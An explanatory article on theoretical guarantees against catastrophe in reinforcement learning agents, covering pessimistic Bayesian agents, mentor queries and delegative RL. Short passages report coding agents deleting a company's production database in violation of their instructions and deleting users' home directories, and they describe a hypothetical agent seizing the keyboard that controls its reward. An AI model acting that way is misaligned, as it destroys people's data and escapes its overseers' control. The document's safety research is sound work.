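# Priors or Smoothness: Two Ways to Bound Catastrophe in Learning Agents

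## Why does a learning agent need an extra assumption to avoid catastrophe?

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions, observes the results and adjusts its later choices to do better. Most of this theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent receives a number called the reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. At the start, the agent does not know its environment, the rule that determines which observations and rewards follow which actions, and it learns this rule by acting.

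Learning by acting works well when mistakes do little harm, but badly when one mistake can end the whole task. In this literature, a catastrophe is an irreparable error, one that no later good performance can make up for. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car crash, which no amount of excellent driving afterwards can undo.

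No algorithm can guarantee both safety and good performance in every environment, so any such guarantee depends on an assumption about the world. Theorists have mostly assumed either that the agent's initial beliefs give some probability to the true environment or that risk changes gradually between similar situations.

### Two environments and one fatal choice

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example that shows why an agent needs an extra assumption. An agent has two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes b, it moves permanently to another state, where its reward is 0 whatever it does. That state is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can no longer achieve high long-run reward. A second environment has the same structure but with a and b exchanged, so b gives the reward of 1 and a leads to the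 trap. Before its first action, the agent has no observation that distinguishes the two environments.

Theorists measure the damage as regret, the gap between the agent's performance and that of a reference policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). If the reference policy would earn 97 over a hundred steps and the agent earns 90, the regret is 7. Theorists usually aim for regret that grows more slowly than the horizon T, the number of steps. The average regret per step then shrinks towards zero, and the agent has in effect learned the environment.

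Suppose the agent's first action is a with probability p. If a is the fatal action, the agent's expected regret over T steps is pT. If b is fatal, its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. These add up to at least T, so in one of the two environments the agent's expected regret is at least T/2, half the total reward available. Better reasoning later doesn't help, because the agent can tell the environments apart only after it has chosen between a and b. Simple caution doesn't help either. If a third action did nothing and gave 0 reward, an agent that always took it would avoid the trap but still have regret T.

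The difficulty in this example comes from the trap. If the wrong action merely gave a reward of 0 for one step and left the agent where it was, the agent could try each action once, lose at most 1, and choose correctly from then on. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call their version of the example "Heaven or Hell" because an untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

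### How most regret theory avoids the problem

Most published guarantees avoid this argument by assuming that no mistake is irreparable. The simplest such assumption is that the environment has no traps. For example, it might be ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an environment contains no real danger, since the agent can recover from everything.

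Other work divides time into episodes and returns the agent to its starting state after each one. A fatal choice then ruins only one episode, and the agent can use what it learned in the next.

A less obvious way out is to change the definition of regret. Some definitions compare the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. In Kosoy's example, every policy earns 0 once the agent is in the trap, so its regret from then on is zero even though it has ruined itself. The related notion of asymptotic optimality requires an agent's performance to approach the best available from its current position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent that meets this requirement in every computable environment must keep trying everything. As a result, for any given event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the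 agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated", since a capable agent in the real world would ordinarily have some means of destroying itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, which is a mild assumption for most environments.

These approaches suit a game or a simulator, where someone can restart after a failure. Kosoy gives a spaceship and a surgical operation as counterexamples, in cases where a simulation leaves out intricacies of the physical world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after deployment that never arose in the laboratory. The agent therefore can't do all its dangerous learning in the laboratory, and once deployed it can no longer be reset.

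### What a mentor adds, and what it leaves open

Kosoy argues that the agent needs prior knowledge, and that this requirement is less demanding than it sounds because, for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the agent. Engineers can try to write it as a formal specification, but much of it is intuitive and hard to formalise. Alternatively, they can give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that it can ask to choose or show an action.

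A single such request, or query, solves the two-environment problem. If the mentor knows which action is safe and takes a, the agent learns that a is safe without the risk of trying b, and its regret is zero.

The agent still has to decide when to ask. Asking at every step makes it as safe as the mentor but saves the mentor no work, and never asking leaves it in the same position as the agent in Kosoy's example. Theorists therefore usually require the share of steps with queries to fall towards zero as the horizon grows. Suppose the agent is in a building with thousands of rooms, each with its own actions a and b, one of them fatal. The mentor's answer in one room doesn't help the agent choose in the next unless something connects the rooms. Real environments are more like this building than like Kosoy's single choice, because an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the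 same state twice, as Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general an agent that asks too rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a mentor who watches the agent and steps in may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, including one too complicated for the mentor ever to have stumbled into. Relying on the mentor to intervene would relieve the agent of the decision, but it requires trusting the mentor to spot every danger in the agent's behaviour, which is a much stronger assumption than trusting the mentor to act safely.

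### Two grounds for asking

A prior-based agent asks for help when a credible world-model predicts disaster. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. The prior is the probability the agent assigns to each world-model before seeing any data, and the posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, multiplying each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

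Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, and pressing its start button wrecks it only if it is faulty. An agent has a world-model for each case and gives each a prior probability of 1/2. At each step, a green lamp lights with probability 0.8 if the machine is sound and 0.2 if it is faulty. The posterior probability of "faulty" is 0.2 after one green light, about 0.06 after two, and about 0.015 after three. Cohen and Hutter's agent collects its most probable world-models until they cover more than a set share of the posterior, say 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. At 95%, the faulty model is still in this set after two green lights and drops out after the third. While the faulty model is in the set, the agent will not choose to press the button itself if it has a safer plan. It becomes likely to query the mentor when the mentor's policy seems clearly more rewarding than the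 agent's own worst-case plan.

The method works only if the prior gives the truth a probability above zero. Updating multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability, so no amount of evidence can raise it from zero. Cohen and Hutter answer that the prior can include an enormous set of hypotheses, roughly every environment that a computer program could describe, which makes the assumption nearly harmless. They accept that the calculation then becomes intractable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that the designer needs both a prior that contains the truth, or something close to it, and an environment in which a computer can work out the posterior. A short list of hypotheses makes the posterior easy to compute but seldom includes the real world.

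A regularity-based agent asks its mentor for help when its situation is unlike those the mentor has already shown it how to handle. It needs a way to measure the distance between situations and a limit on how fast risk can change with that distance. The limit is the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most a function can change per unit of distance between inputs. If a vehicle's chance of tipping over changes by at most 0.02 for each extra kilometre per hour, L is 0.02, and going 3 km/h faster adds at most 0.06 to the risk.

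Plaut, Zhu and Russell apply the idea to the mentor's actions and call the assumption local generalization: an action that the mentor took in one state is nearly as safe in a nearby state, with its safety falling by at most L times the distance between the two. If L is 0.02, copying the mentor's action from a state 0.5 units away reduces safety by at most one percentage point. Copying it from 40 units away could reduce safety by 80 points, so the agent should ask the mentor instead. In the building with thousands of rooms, the agent needs similar-looking rooms to have similar dangers, but it doesn't need a theory of how the world works.

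An agent cannot safely test either assumption by trial, because it may cause a catastrophe in finding out that the assumption is false, so the justification has to come from outside the agent's experience.

### Total risk and average risk

Even if one of these assumptions holds, the guarantee in the resulting theorem still matters, because an agent's average error can be near zero while catastrophe is almost certain.

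Suppose an agent runs for T = 10,000 steps, with a 1% chance of catastrophe at each step it reaches. Its average error is 0.01. If that rate falls as 1/√T on longer horizons, the average error goes to zero and the agent passes the ordinary test for successful learning. But its chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Even a per-step risk of 1/T is too high. The expected number of errors is then about one however long the agent runs, which would be an excellent result in ordinary learning theory, but the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. The total risk vanishes only if the per-step risk shrinks faster than 1/T. At a per-step risk of one in a hundred million, the 10,000-step agent has a total risk of about one in ten thousand.

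Plaut, Zhu and Russell build this into their objective. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, given that none has happened yet, and the agent tries to maximise the *product* of the payoffs. By the chain rule of probability, this product is the chance of getting through the whole run, even if the risks at different steps are not independent. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the aim is to make this total gap go to zero.

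Such a result guarantees safety only relative to the mentor. If the mentor would survive the run with probability 0.9, the survival probability of an agent with vanishing regret approaches 0.9 or higher. If the mentor is almost sure to suffer a catastrophe over a long enough run, the agent may suffer one too.

When regret counts lost reward, the effect of a trap depends on when the agent falls into it. Kosoy compares the agent with a reference policy that starts from the same state and then follows its own path, as do Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues. An early fall into a trap therefore adds nearly all the later reward to the agent's regret. A small average regret rules out a substantial chance of early ruin, provided that the trap forfeits most of the reward. It gives less assurance against late ruin, because an agent that falls into a trap in the last 1% of its run loses at most 1% of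 the available reward. Late ruin might be tolerable for a warehouse robot, but it plainly is not for a surgeon's assistant.

### A robot and a language-model agent

Whether either assumption is reasonable depends on the agent, and two cases make useful tests.

One example is a robot whose controller settings engineers tune on the real machine. A controller turns sensor readings into motor commands, and its behaviour depends on a few numbers. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a cart that must balance a pole while moving to new positions. The cart's controller has four such numbers, and the example tunes one of them between −10 and −2, scoring each setting on a 30-second trial. Bayesian optimization, the method the paper surveys, fits a probabilistic model to the scores so far, uses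 it to pick the next setting to try, and updates it with the result. The review covers 110 studies on physical hardware.

Some settings can break the hardware. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) describes how ordinary optimizers may try unsafe settings while searching for good ones and cause safety-critical failures. The paper's method starts from settings known to be safe and tries only those that satisfy the safety constraints with high probability. The researchers demonstrated it on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Nobody answers queries during a run, so the safe starting settings partly replace the mentor, and the algorithm decides which settings to try instead of when to ask.

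The other case is a language-model agent that runs commands on live computer systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. In April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS in a single call to the cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

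Three months later, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces, Thibault Sottiaux said that the model had most often tried to set up a temporary home directory by redefining the variable that holds the directory's location, and had deleted the user's real home directory by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, which would have limited what it could access.

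Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which the model drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. In separate tests, destructive actions such as data loss were significantly less likely. But even a lower risk per task can still add up to a large total risk over enough tasks.

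Some deployed agents already ask for help under rules that people wrote in advance. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an approval policy under which its coding agent must stop and ask before, for example, leaving the sandbox, using the network or running a command outside a trusted set. Such a rule depends on someone having drawn up the right list, but it doesn't require a prior over world-models or a measure of distance between situations.

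## How does a pessimistic Bayesian agent turn prior mass into a safety bound?

Cohen and Hutter designed their agent for dangers that nobody has listed. Their main theorem bounds the probability that the agent itself ever causes any given event that has never happened before, provided that a computer could recognise the event with little enough computation. The bound depends on how much prior probability the agent gives to the true environment, how hard the event is to describe, and how cautious the designers make the agent.

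### How the agent chooses an action

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, meaning that they can be listed, even if the list never ends. Such a list can include every environment that a computer program can simulate, because programs are finite strings of symbols. A world-model can use the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, so the theory doesn't require the agent to revisit a state. Each world-model ν has a prior probability w(ν) above zero, and these probabilities add up to 1. The true environment, μ, must be on the list.

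At each step the agent ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It then computes each policy's value in each of these models, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying the sum by 1 − γ keeps values in the same range. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest value across these models, and the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

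Suppose there are three world-models and two plans, with these values:

| | Model 1 (posterior 0.70) | Model 2 (posterior 0.26) | Model 3 (posterior 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Plan B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over all three models, get about 0.72 for plan A and 0.55 for plan B, and choose A. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models, which together hold 0.96 of the posterior. Its worst cases are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so it chooses B. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, describes the same idea as a game against an adversary. From the world-models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, the adversary picks the one in which the agent does worst.

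### When the agent asks the mentor

A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, because some plausible model usually predicts that a new action will go badly. The mentor explores instead. The agent keeps a second list, of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It updates their probabilities only at steps where the mentor acts.

To decide whether to query, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors, a technique called Thompson sampling. Let X be the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model, and let Y be the best pessimistic value the agent can achieve by itself. The agent queries if X exceeds Y + Z, where Z is a positive random number drawn anew each time. In the example above, Y is 0.5. If X is 0.8 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent queries with probability 0.15. If X is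 0.4, it doesn't query.

Cohen and Hutter add another rule, which they call the zero condition. If Y is 0, meaning that every available plan earns nothing in some model in the top set, the agent always hands the step to the mentor. The safety proof uses only this rule, while the comparison of X with Y matters for performance.

### The theorem and the twin world

An event E, in the theorem, is a set of histories that each end with an action. E happens when the latest action completes one of those histories. The designers don't have to write E into the agent or even know how to define it. Cohen and Hutter call their result the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, and it bounds the probability that the agent, rather than the mentor, is ever the first to make E happen:

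P(the agent itself causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. The bound contains no horizon T, so it limits the total risk over the agent's lifetime, however long that is.

The proof starts with a second environment, μ_E, which is identical to the true environment μ until E happens and then pays a reward of 0 forever. Before E happens, the agent can't discover that μ_E is false, because both models give the same probability to everything the agent has seen. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor at every step, and their ratio stays at its prior value, c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ). If c_E is 1/1,024 and experience raises the posterior on μ to 1/2, the posterior on μ_E rises to 1/2,048.

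If the twin is in the agent's top set and E has not happened, the agent will not cause E. Any plan whose next action completes E earns nothing in the twin world, so its pessimistic value is 0. The agent prefers any plan with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, the zero condition applies and the mentor takes the step.

The twin is in the top set whenever its posterior exceeds 1 − β, because the top set holds more than β of the posterior and the models outside it share less than 1 − β. The agent can therefore cause E only if the twin's posterior has fallen to 1 − β or lower. Because the ratio of the twin's posterior to the truth's is fixed at c_E, this happens only if the truth's posterior has fallen to (1 − β)/c_E or lower.

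The argument works only if the agent's list of world-models includes the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that runs within chosen limits on time and memory. A program for the twin runs μ and also checks at each step whether E has happened, so both tasks together must stay within those limits. If the list has every world-model that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by some power of the number of steps), and μ is one of them, it also has a twin for every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time. Another kind of list would work equally well if it contained ν_E whenever it contained ν. A short, hand-made list with the truth on it but no twins would give no protection under this theorem, because the protection comes from the prior weight on a false model.

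### Why the truth rarely loses much weight

Bad luck can lower the posterior on a true hypothesis. The lamp on the earlier machine lights green with probability 0.8 if the machine is sound and 0.2 if it is faulty. Even if the machine is sound, the lamp fails to light green on one step in five, on average. If this happens at the first step, the posterior on "sound" falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Such falls follow a rule that is easiest to see in the reciprocal of the posterior, which starts at 2. With probability 0.8 the light is green, the posterior rises to 0.8 and the reciprocal falls to 1.25. With probability 0.2 the posterior falls to 0.2 and the reciprocal rises to 5. The expected reciprocal after one step is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, the same as its starting value. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value a martingale.

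Cohen and Hutter prove that the reciprocal of the posterior on the true model μ is a martingale when μ generates the data. By Bayes' rule, this reciprocal is the probability that the agent's weighted mixture of models gave to the history, divided by the prior weight w(μ) times the probability that μ gave to it. The expected next value weights each possible observation by its probability under μ. That weight cancels the new factor in the denominator, leaving the mixture's probabilities for the next observation. These add up to 1, so the expected next value equals the current one. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the result holds however the agent and mentor choose their actions.

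If a martingale can't go below zero, the probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, credit this inequality to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis and explain it through betting. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar, bets at fair odds, can never lose more than that dollar and stops on reaching 100 dollars. Fair bets can't raise the gambler's expected holding above one dollar, so the chance of reaching 100 dollars is at most 1 in 100. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the case c = 2, where the chance of ever doubling one's money in a run of fair bets is at most one half.

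Applying the inequality to the reciprocal posterior shows that the probability of the truth's posterior ever dropping to w(μ)/c is at most 1/c. The agent can cause E only if that posterior drops to (1 − β)/c_E, which corresponds to c = c_E·w(μ)/(1 − β). The probability that the agent causes E is therefore at most 1/c = (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)), which is the theorem's bound.

Since c_E·w(μ) equals w(μ_E), the bound is (1 − β)/w(μ_E), the share of the posterior the agent may ignore divided by the prior on the twin. For this bound to be small, the designers have to make the ignored share much smaller than the probability the agent initially gives to a world where E is ruinous.

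The protection ends the first time E happens. The twin predicts zero reward after E, so a single positive reward then reduces its posterior to zero. If the mentor once does something risky without harm, the theorem no longer protects against the agent doing the same. It still protects against a narrower event that hasn't happened yet, such as doing the same thing at night, but that event has its own constant, which may be smaller.

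### What the bound costs

Suppose w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and c_E is 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. The prior on the twin is then 2⁻³⁰, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. To bound the probability of failure at 1%, 1 − β must be at most a hundredth of that, about 9.3 × 10⁻¹², so β must be at least about 0.9999999999907. With β = 0.99, the upper bound on the probability is about ten million, which guarantees nothing.

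These figures are generous because they assume very short descriptions. Many theorists in this tradition give a world-model a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ if its shortest program is n bits long. Under that rule, a prior of 2⁻²⁰ corresponds to a world that can be described in 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, and c_E = 2⁻¹⁰ corresponds to an event that takes ten more bits to describe. Each additional bit in either description halves the permitted value of 1 − β.

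Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could take the first N actions and the agent could then use its posterior as the new prior. If those steps raised the probability of μ to 1/2, the permitted 1 − β in the example would grow from 9.3 × 10⁻¹² to about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. But c_E wouldn't change, and the probability of μ couldn't reach 1, because no evidence gathered before E can distinguish the twins.

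The designers also need some idea of c_E before they can choose β. In a plain-language summary, Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of an event to avoid, and says that one needs to know only an upper bound on its computational complexity. That bound is enough to put the twin on the list. But to reach a 1% target, the designers must also estimate how small the twin's prior might be, which means guessing the length of a definition that nobody has written.

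High values of β make the agent hard to use. At β = 0.9999999999907, any world-model with a posterior above 9.3 × 10⁻¹² can lead the agent to reject a plan. *Safety cases for Pessimism* gives the example of a model in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. The proof also doesn't require E to be bad. A harmless novelty has a twin too, and if the twin has enough weight, the agent will leave the novelty to the mentor.

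The argument that the agent would be useful assumes much less caution than the safety guarantee requires. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor, because people very often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. They offer this argument informally, and it may well be right, but at 99% the theorem gives no guarantee in the example above. An agent with the required β could act only on patterns that are almost certain to be real.

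A second informal argument suggests that moderate caution might still prevent some disasters. Suppose the agent has two theories of its reward. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent might seize the keyboard if it gave the second theory enough weight. A pessimistic agent that keeps both theories in its top set would expect this to make the operators unhappy, so it would give the plan a low pessimistic value. Cohen thinks this protection requires a much lower β than the theorem does. But the theory about the operators would have to be in the top set, and Cohen offers no proof that it would be.

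### Matching the mentor while asking less

An agent that queried the mentor at every step would satisfy the safety theorem trivially, so Cohen and Hutter also prove that their agent learns to act without help. With probability 1, its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that it queries goes to zero.

By the martingale argument, the posterior probability of the true world-model never sinks to zero. Every other world-model either loses its posterior probability or comes to agree with the true one about the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour. So in the long run, every model in the top set predicts those consequences correctly.

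Now suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. At those steps, the agent would have a probability that doesn't shrink to zero of drawing both the true world-model and the correct mentor-model, seeing the advantage and querying. With enough runs of queries, the top models would come to predict what follows from one step of the mentor's policy, then two steps, then three. Copying the mentor for that long would then have a pessimistic value close to its true value. The agent already chooses the plan with the highest pessimistic value, so any remaining advantage must come from rewards further ahead. Discounting shrinks those rewards towards zero as the runs get longer, which contradicts the fixed margin.

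These performance results need two conditions that the safety bound does not. The mentor's policy must be on the agent's list of mentor-models, and the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some fixed positive number, even though its world-models allow rewards of zero. Without that gap, the pessimistic value could keep returning to 0, and the agent could keep handing over control forever. Cohen notes that if the operators broke the reward condition, only the performance results would fail.

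Like asymptotic optimality, the performance guarantee measures performance from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap could satisfy it. Any assurance that the agent avoids the trap has to come from the safety theorem. Also, a query probability that goes to zero doesn't imply that the queries stop. An agent that queried with probability 1/t at step t, independently each time, would never stop querying, though the gaps between queries would grow.

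### When the mentor completes the event

The safety theorem rules out catastrophe only if the mentor doesn't cause it. Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary that seems to keep the agent's behaviour close to a safe mentor's. If a program can recognise, with little enough computation, actions that the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as β approaches 1. Novelty doesn't make every design more careful. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines agents that maximize reward while staying statistically close to a Bayesian imitation of people, and finds that a simple unprecedented event can let them follow a simple reward-maximizing policy instead.

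Yet the pessimistic agent doesn't become a copy of its mentor. In a simple example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, for an average reward of 3/4. Whatever the value of β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, because its value must at least approach 3/4 at every late step, including those when it plays tails. With γ = 0.9, strict alternation starting from tails has a value of only about 0.74, so after playing tails the agent has to play heads more than half the time to bring its value up to about 3/4.

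Let E now be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the actions come from a coin slightly biased towards heads. E would have a small probability if the mentor chose every action, but Cohen and Hutter show that it happens with probability 1 when the agent is in charge most of the time.

This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, but it exposes a limit. If E is simple enough to recognise and β is high enough, the agent is unlikely to complete E. Since E is certain to happen, the mentor must usually complete it. A mentor that would rarely cause E if it acted alone almost always causes it when it shares control with the agent.

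The same thing can happen with a real hazard. Suppose E is an explosion and the agent can light a fuse that burns for ten steps. Lighting the fuse doesn't complete E. In the twin world the rewards stop only after the tenth step, so the plan can have a value of up to 1 − γ¹⁰, which is about 0.65 if γ is 0.9 and 0.10 if γ is 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.9 might light the fuse if its safe plans all had pessimistic values below 0.65. When the fuse has burned down, every action completes E and every plan has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent then hands control to the mentor, who can't prevent the explosion, so E happens even though the theorem holds.

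The designers can avoid this by choosing a different event, such as "taking an action that will eventually cause an explosion with probability at least p". The agent completes that event when it lights the fuse, so the theorem applies at the right moment. But a program must predict the future to recognise such an action, and Cohen cautions that the new event may be in a harder complexity class than the explosion. The alternative is to trust the mentor to avoid E even from positions the agent has created. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) raises this as an open question for a successor to the pessimistic agent, because each mentor inherits the consequences of what others have done.

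### No deadline and no practical algorithm

The safety bound applies from the first step, but the performance results hold only in the limit. They don't bound how many steps the agent needs to become nearly as good as its mentor, or how many queries it makes before then. As the two-environment example showed, traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments. Commenting on Cohen's summary, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah warned that an agent with a safe β might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. For any fixed β below 1, the theorem on queries implies that constant deferral must eventually end, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a finite-time regret bound for their simpler successor, but that agent is not computable.

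Computation is the other obstacle. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for an approximate version of their agent has to examine world-models until the unexamined ones can hold less than a share 1 − β of the posterior. It then plans by going through every possible future up to a certain depth. With just two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step can go in eight ways. If γ = 0.9, estimating values to within 0.1 means looking 22 steps ahead, which gives 8²², or about 7 × 10¹⁹, possible futures. The algorithm has to assess them under every model in the top set.

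Any practical version would therefore replace the exact posterior and the exhaustive planning with approximations that the proof doesn't cover. Cohen accepts that nobody may ever find approximations that keep the safety results. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) studies agents that use a learned predictor in place of the ideal Bayesian mixture, and shows by counterexample that such an agent can match the ideal agent's decisions about when to defer and still fail to avoid the events that the ideal agent avoids.

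## How does delegative reinforcement learning keep an agent out of traps?

Cohen and Hutter's agent can handle almost any computable world, but their theorems don't limit how long it takes to become useful. Kosoy proves such a limit for a much narrower class of worlds, which may still contain traps. At each step of delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts for itself or delegates by querying the mentor, who acts in its place. Kosoy's theorem bounds both the agent's regret and the number of queries.

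### A short list of worlds and a sane mentor

The agent starts with a finite number N of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the probabilities with which the mentor chooses each action in each state. There are finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and knows the reward each state brings. The prior is uniform, so each hypothesis starts with probability 1/N.

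Every hypothesis must also describe a mentor who is "ε-sane" (Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor). Such a mentor never takes an action that reduces the long-run reward the agent can still expect to achieve, and in every state takes an optimal action with probability above ε. Here "optimal" means best for an agent that plans far enough ahead. With ε = 0.1, the mentor may take suboptimal actions almost nine times out of ten, provided they do no lasting harm.

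### How the agent decides when to delegate

The agent divides time into blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, it draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each planned action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on its list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it queries.

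After each step, the agent updates its posterior using the new state and, if it queried, the mentor's choice. It then deletes every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the block the agent takes only actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and queries when no such action exists.

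As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real mentor might take, and the mentor never enters a trap. The agent can therefore enter a trap only after it deletes the true hypothesis.

Deleting hypotheses is risky, but without it the agent might never stop querying the mentor. A hypothesis with a posterior of one in a billion could force a query whenever it assigned zero probability to the mentor taking the planned action. Raising η reduces queries but increases risk, much as raising the ignored share 1 − β does in the pessimistic agent.

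### One query or ten

In the two-environment example, action a is safe under one hypothesis and the mentor always takes it, while under the other hypothesis b is safe and the mentor always takes b. Suppose the agent draws the first hypothesis and plans to take a. The mentor would never take a under the second hypothesis, so the agent queries the mentor. The mentor takes a, which has probability zero under the second hypothesis, so the agent deletes that hypothesis. From then on, the agent takes a at every step without querying again.

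The agent takes longer to learn which action is best when the mentor is less decisive. If there is also a harmless action c that earns 1/2, the mentor might take c nine times out of ten and the safe action that earns 1 otherwise. The agent learns nothing from seeing c, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. It needs ten queries on average to see the mentor take the better action, and from then on it earns 1 at every step. An agent that always delegated would also be safe here, but it would only match the mentor's average of 0.55.

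The hypotheses also let the agent apply an answer from one state to others. In the building with thousands of rooms, suppose action a is safe in every room under one hypothesis, and action b is safe in every room under the other. A single answer then tells the agent which action is safe throughout the building. But if the safe action could vary independently between 1,000 rooms, the list would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses. Kosoy's theorem has no term that grows linearly with the number of states, although Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe its regret bound that way. More states worsen the bound mainly when they require more hypotheses.

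### What the regret bound pays for

Kosoy scales rewards so that total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1. A regret of 0.1 then means the agent falls short of the optimal policy by a tenth of the largest conceivable total. The average regret over the N hypotheses is at most a constant C times the sum of four terms. Here, m is the number of steps in a block, A is the number of actions, and τ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake.

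| Term | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| ηN | Deleting the true hypothesis |
| τ/m | Ending a block in a worse position from which the agent can still recover |
| √((1 − γ) m ln N / η) | Following a wrong hypothesis until the evidence shows that it is wrong |
| (1 − γ) m ln N (1/ε + A) / η² | Letting the mentor act, perhaps less than optimally |

The factor ln N measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and each informative observation uses some of it up. Suppose the agent queries because some hypothesis rules out its planned action. That hypothesis and the one the agent is following both have a probability of at least η, because the agent deletes any hypothesis below that threshold. Under the hypothesis the agent is following, the mentor has a chance above ε of taking the action, so the mentor's choice helps to tell the two hypotheses apart. Kosoy proves that each query yields, on average,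 information of at least the order of ηε, so the expected number of queries is at most of the order of ln N/(ηε).

The term ηN comes from counting deletions. The agent can delete at most N − 1 hypotheses before only one remains. Each deletion has at most an η chance of removing the true hypothesis, so the total chance of removing it is at most η(N − 1). Nothing protects the agent once it has deleted the true hypothesis, so the bound includes the loss of all its reward in that case.

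Deleting hypotheses also complicates the proof, because the agent's beliefs no longer match the exact posterior. Kosoy handles this by comparing the real run with an imaginary one in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent would have deleted it. The agent never enters a trap in the imaginary run, and the two runs differ with probability of order ηN.

The prior mass on the truth is w(μ) = 1/N, so ηN equals η/w(μ). Cohen and Hutter's bound, (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ)), has the same form. Kosoy's bound has no factor c_E because the agent doesn't need twin worlds.

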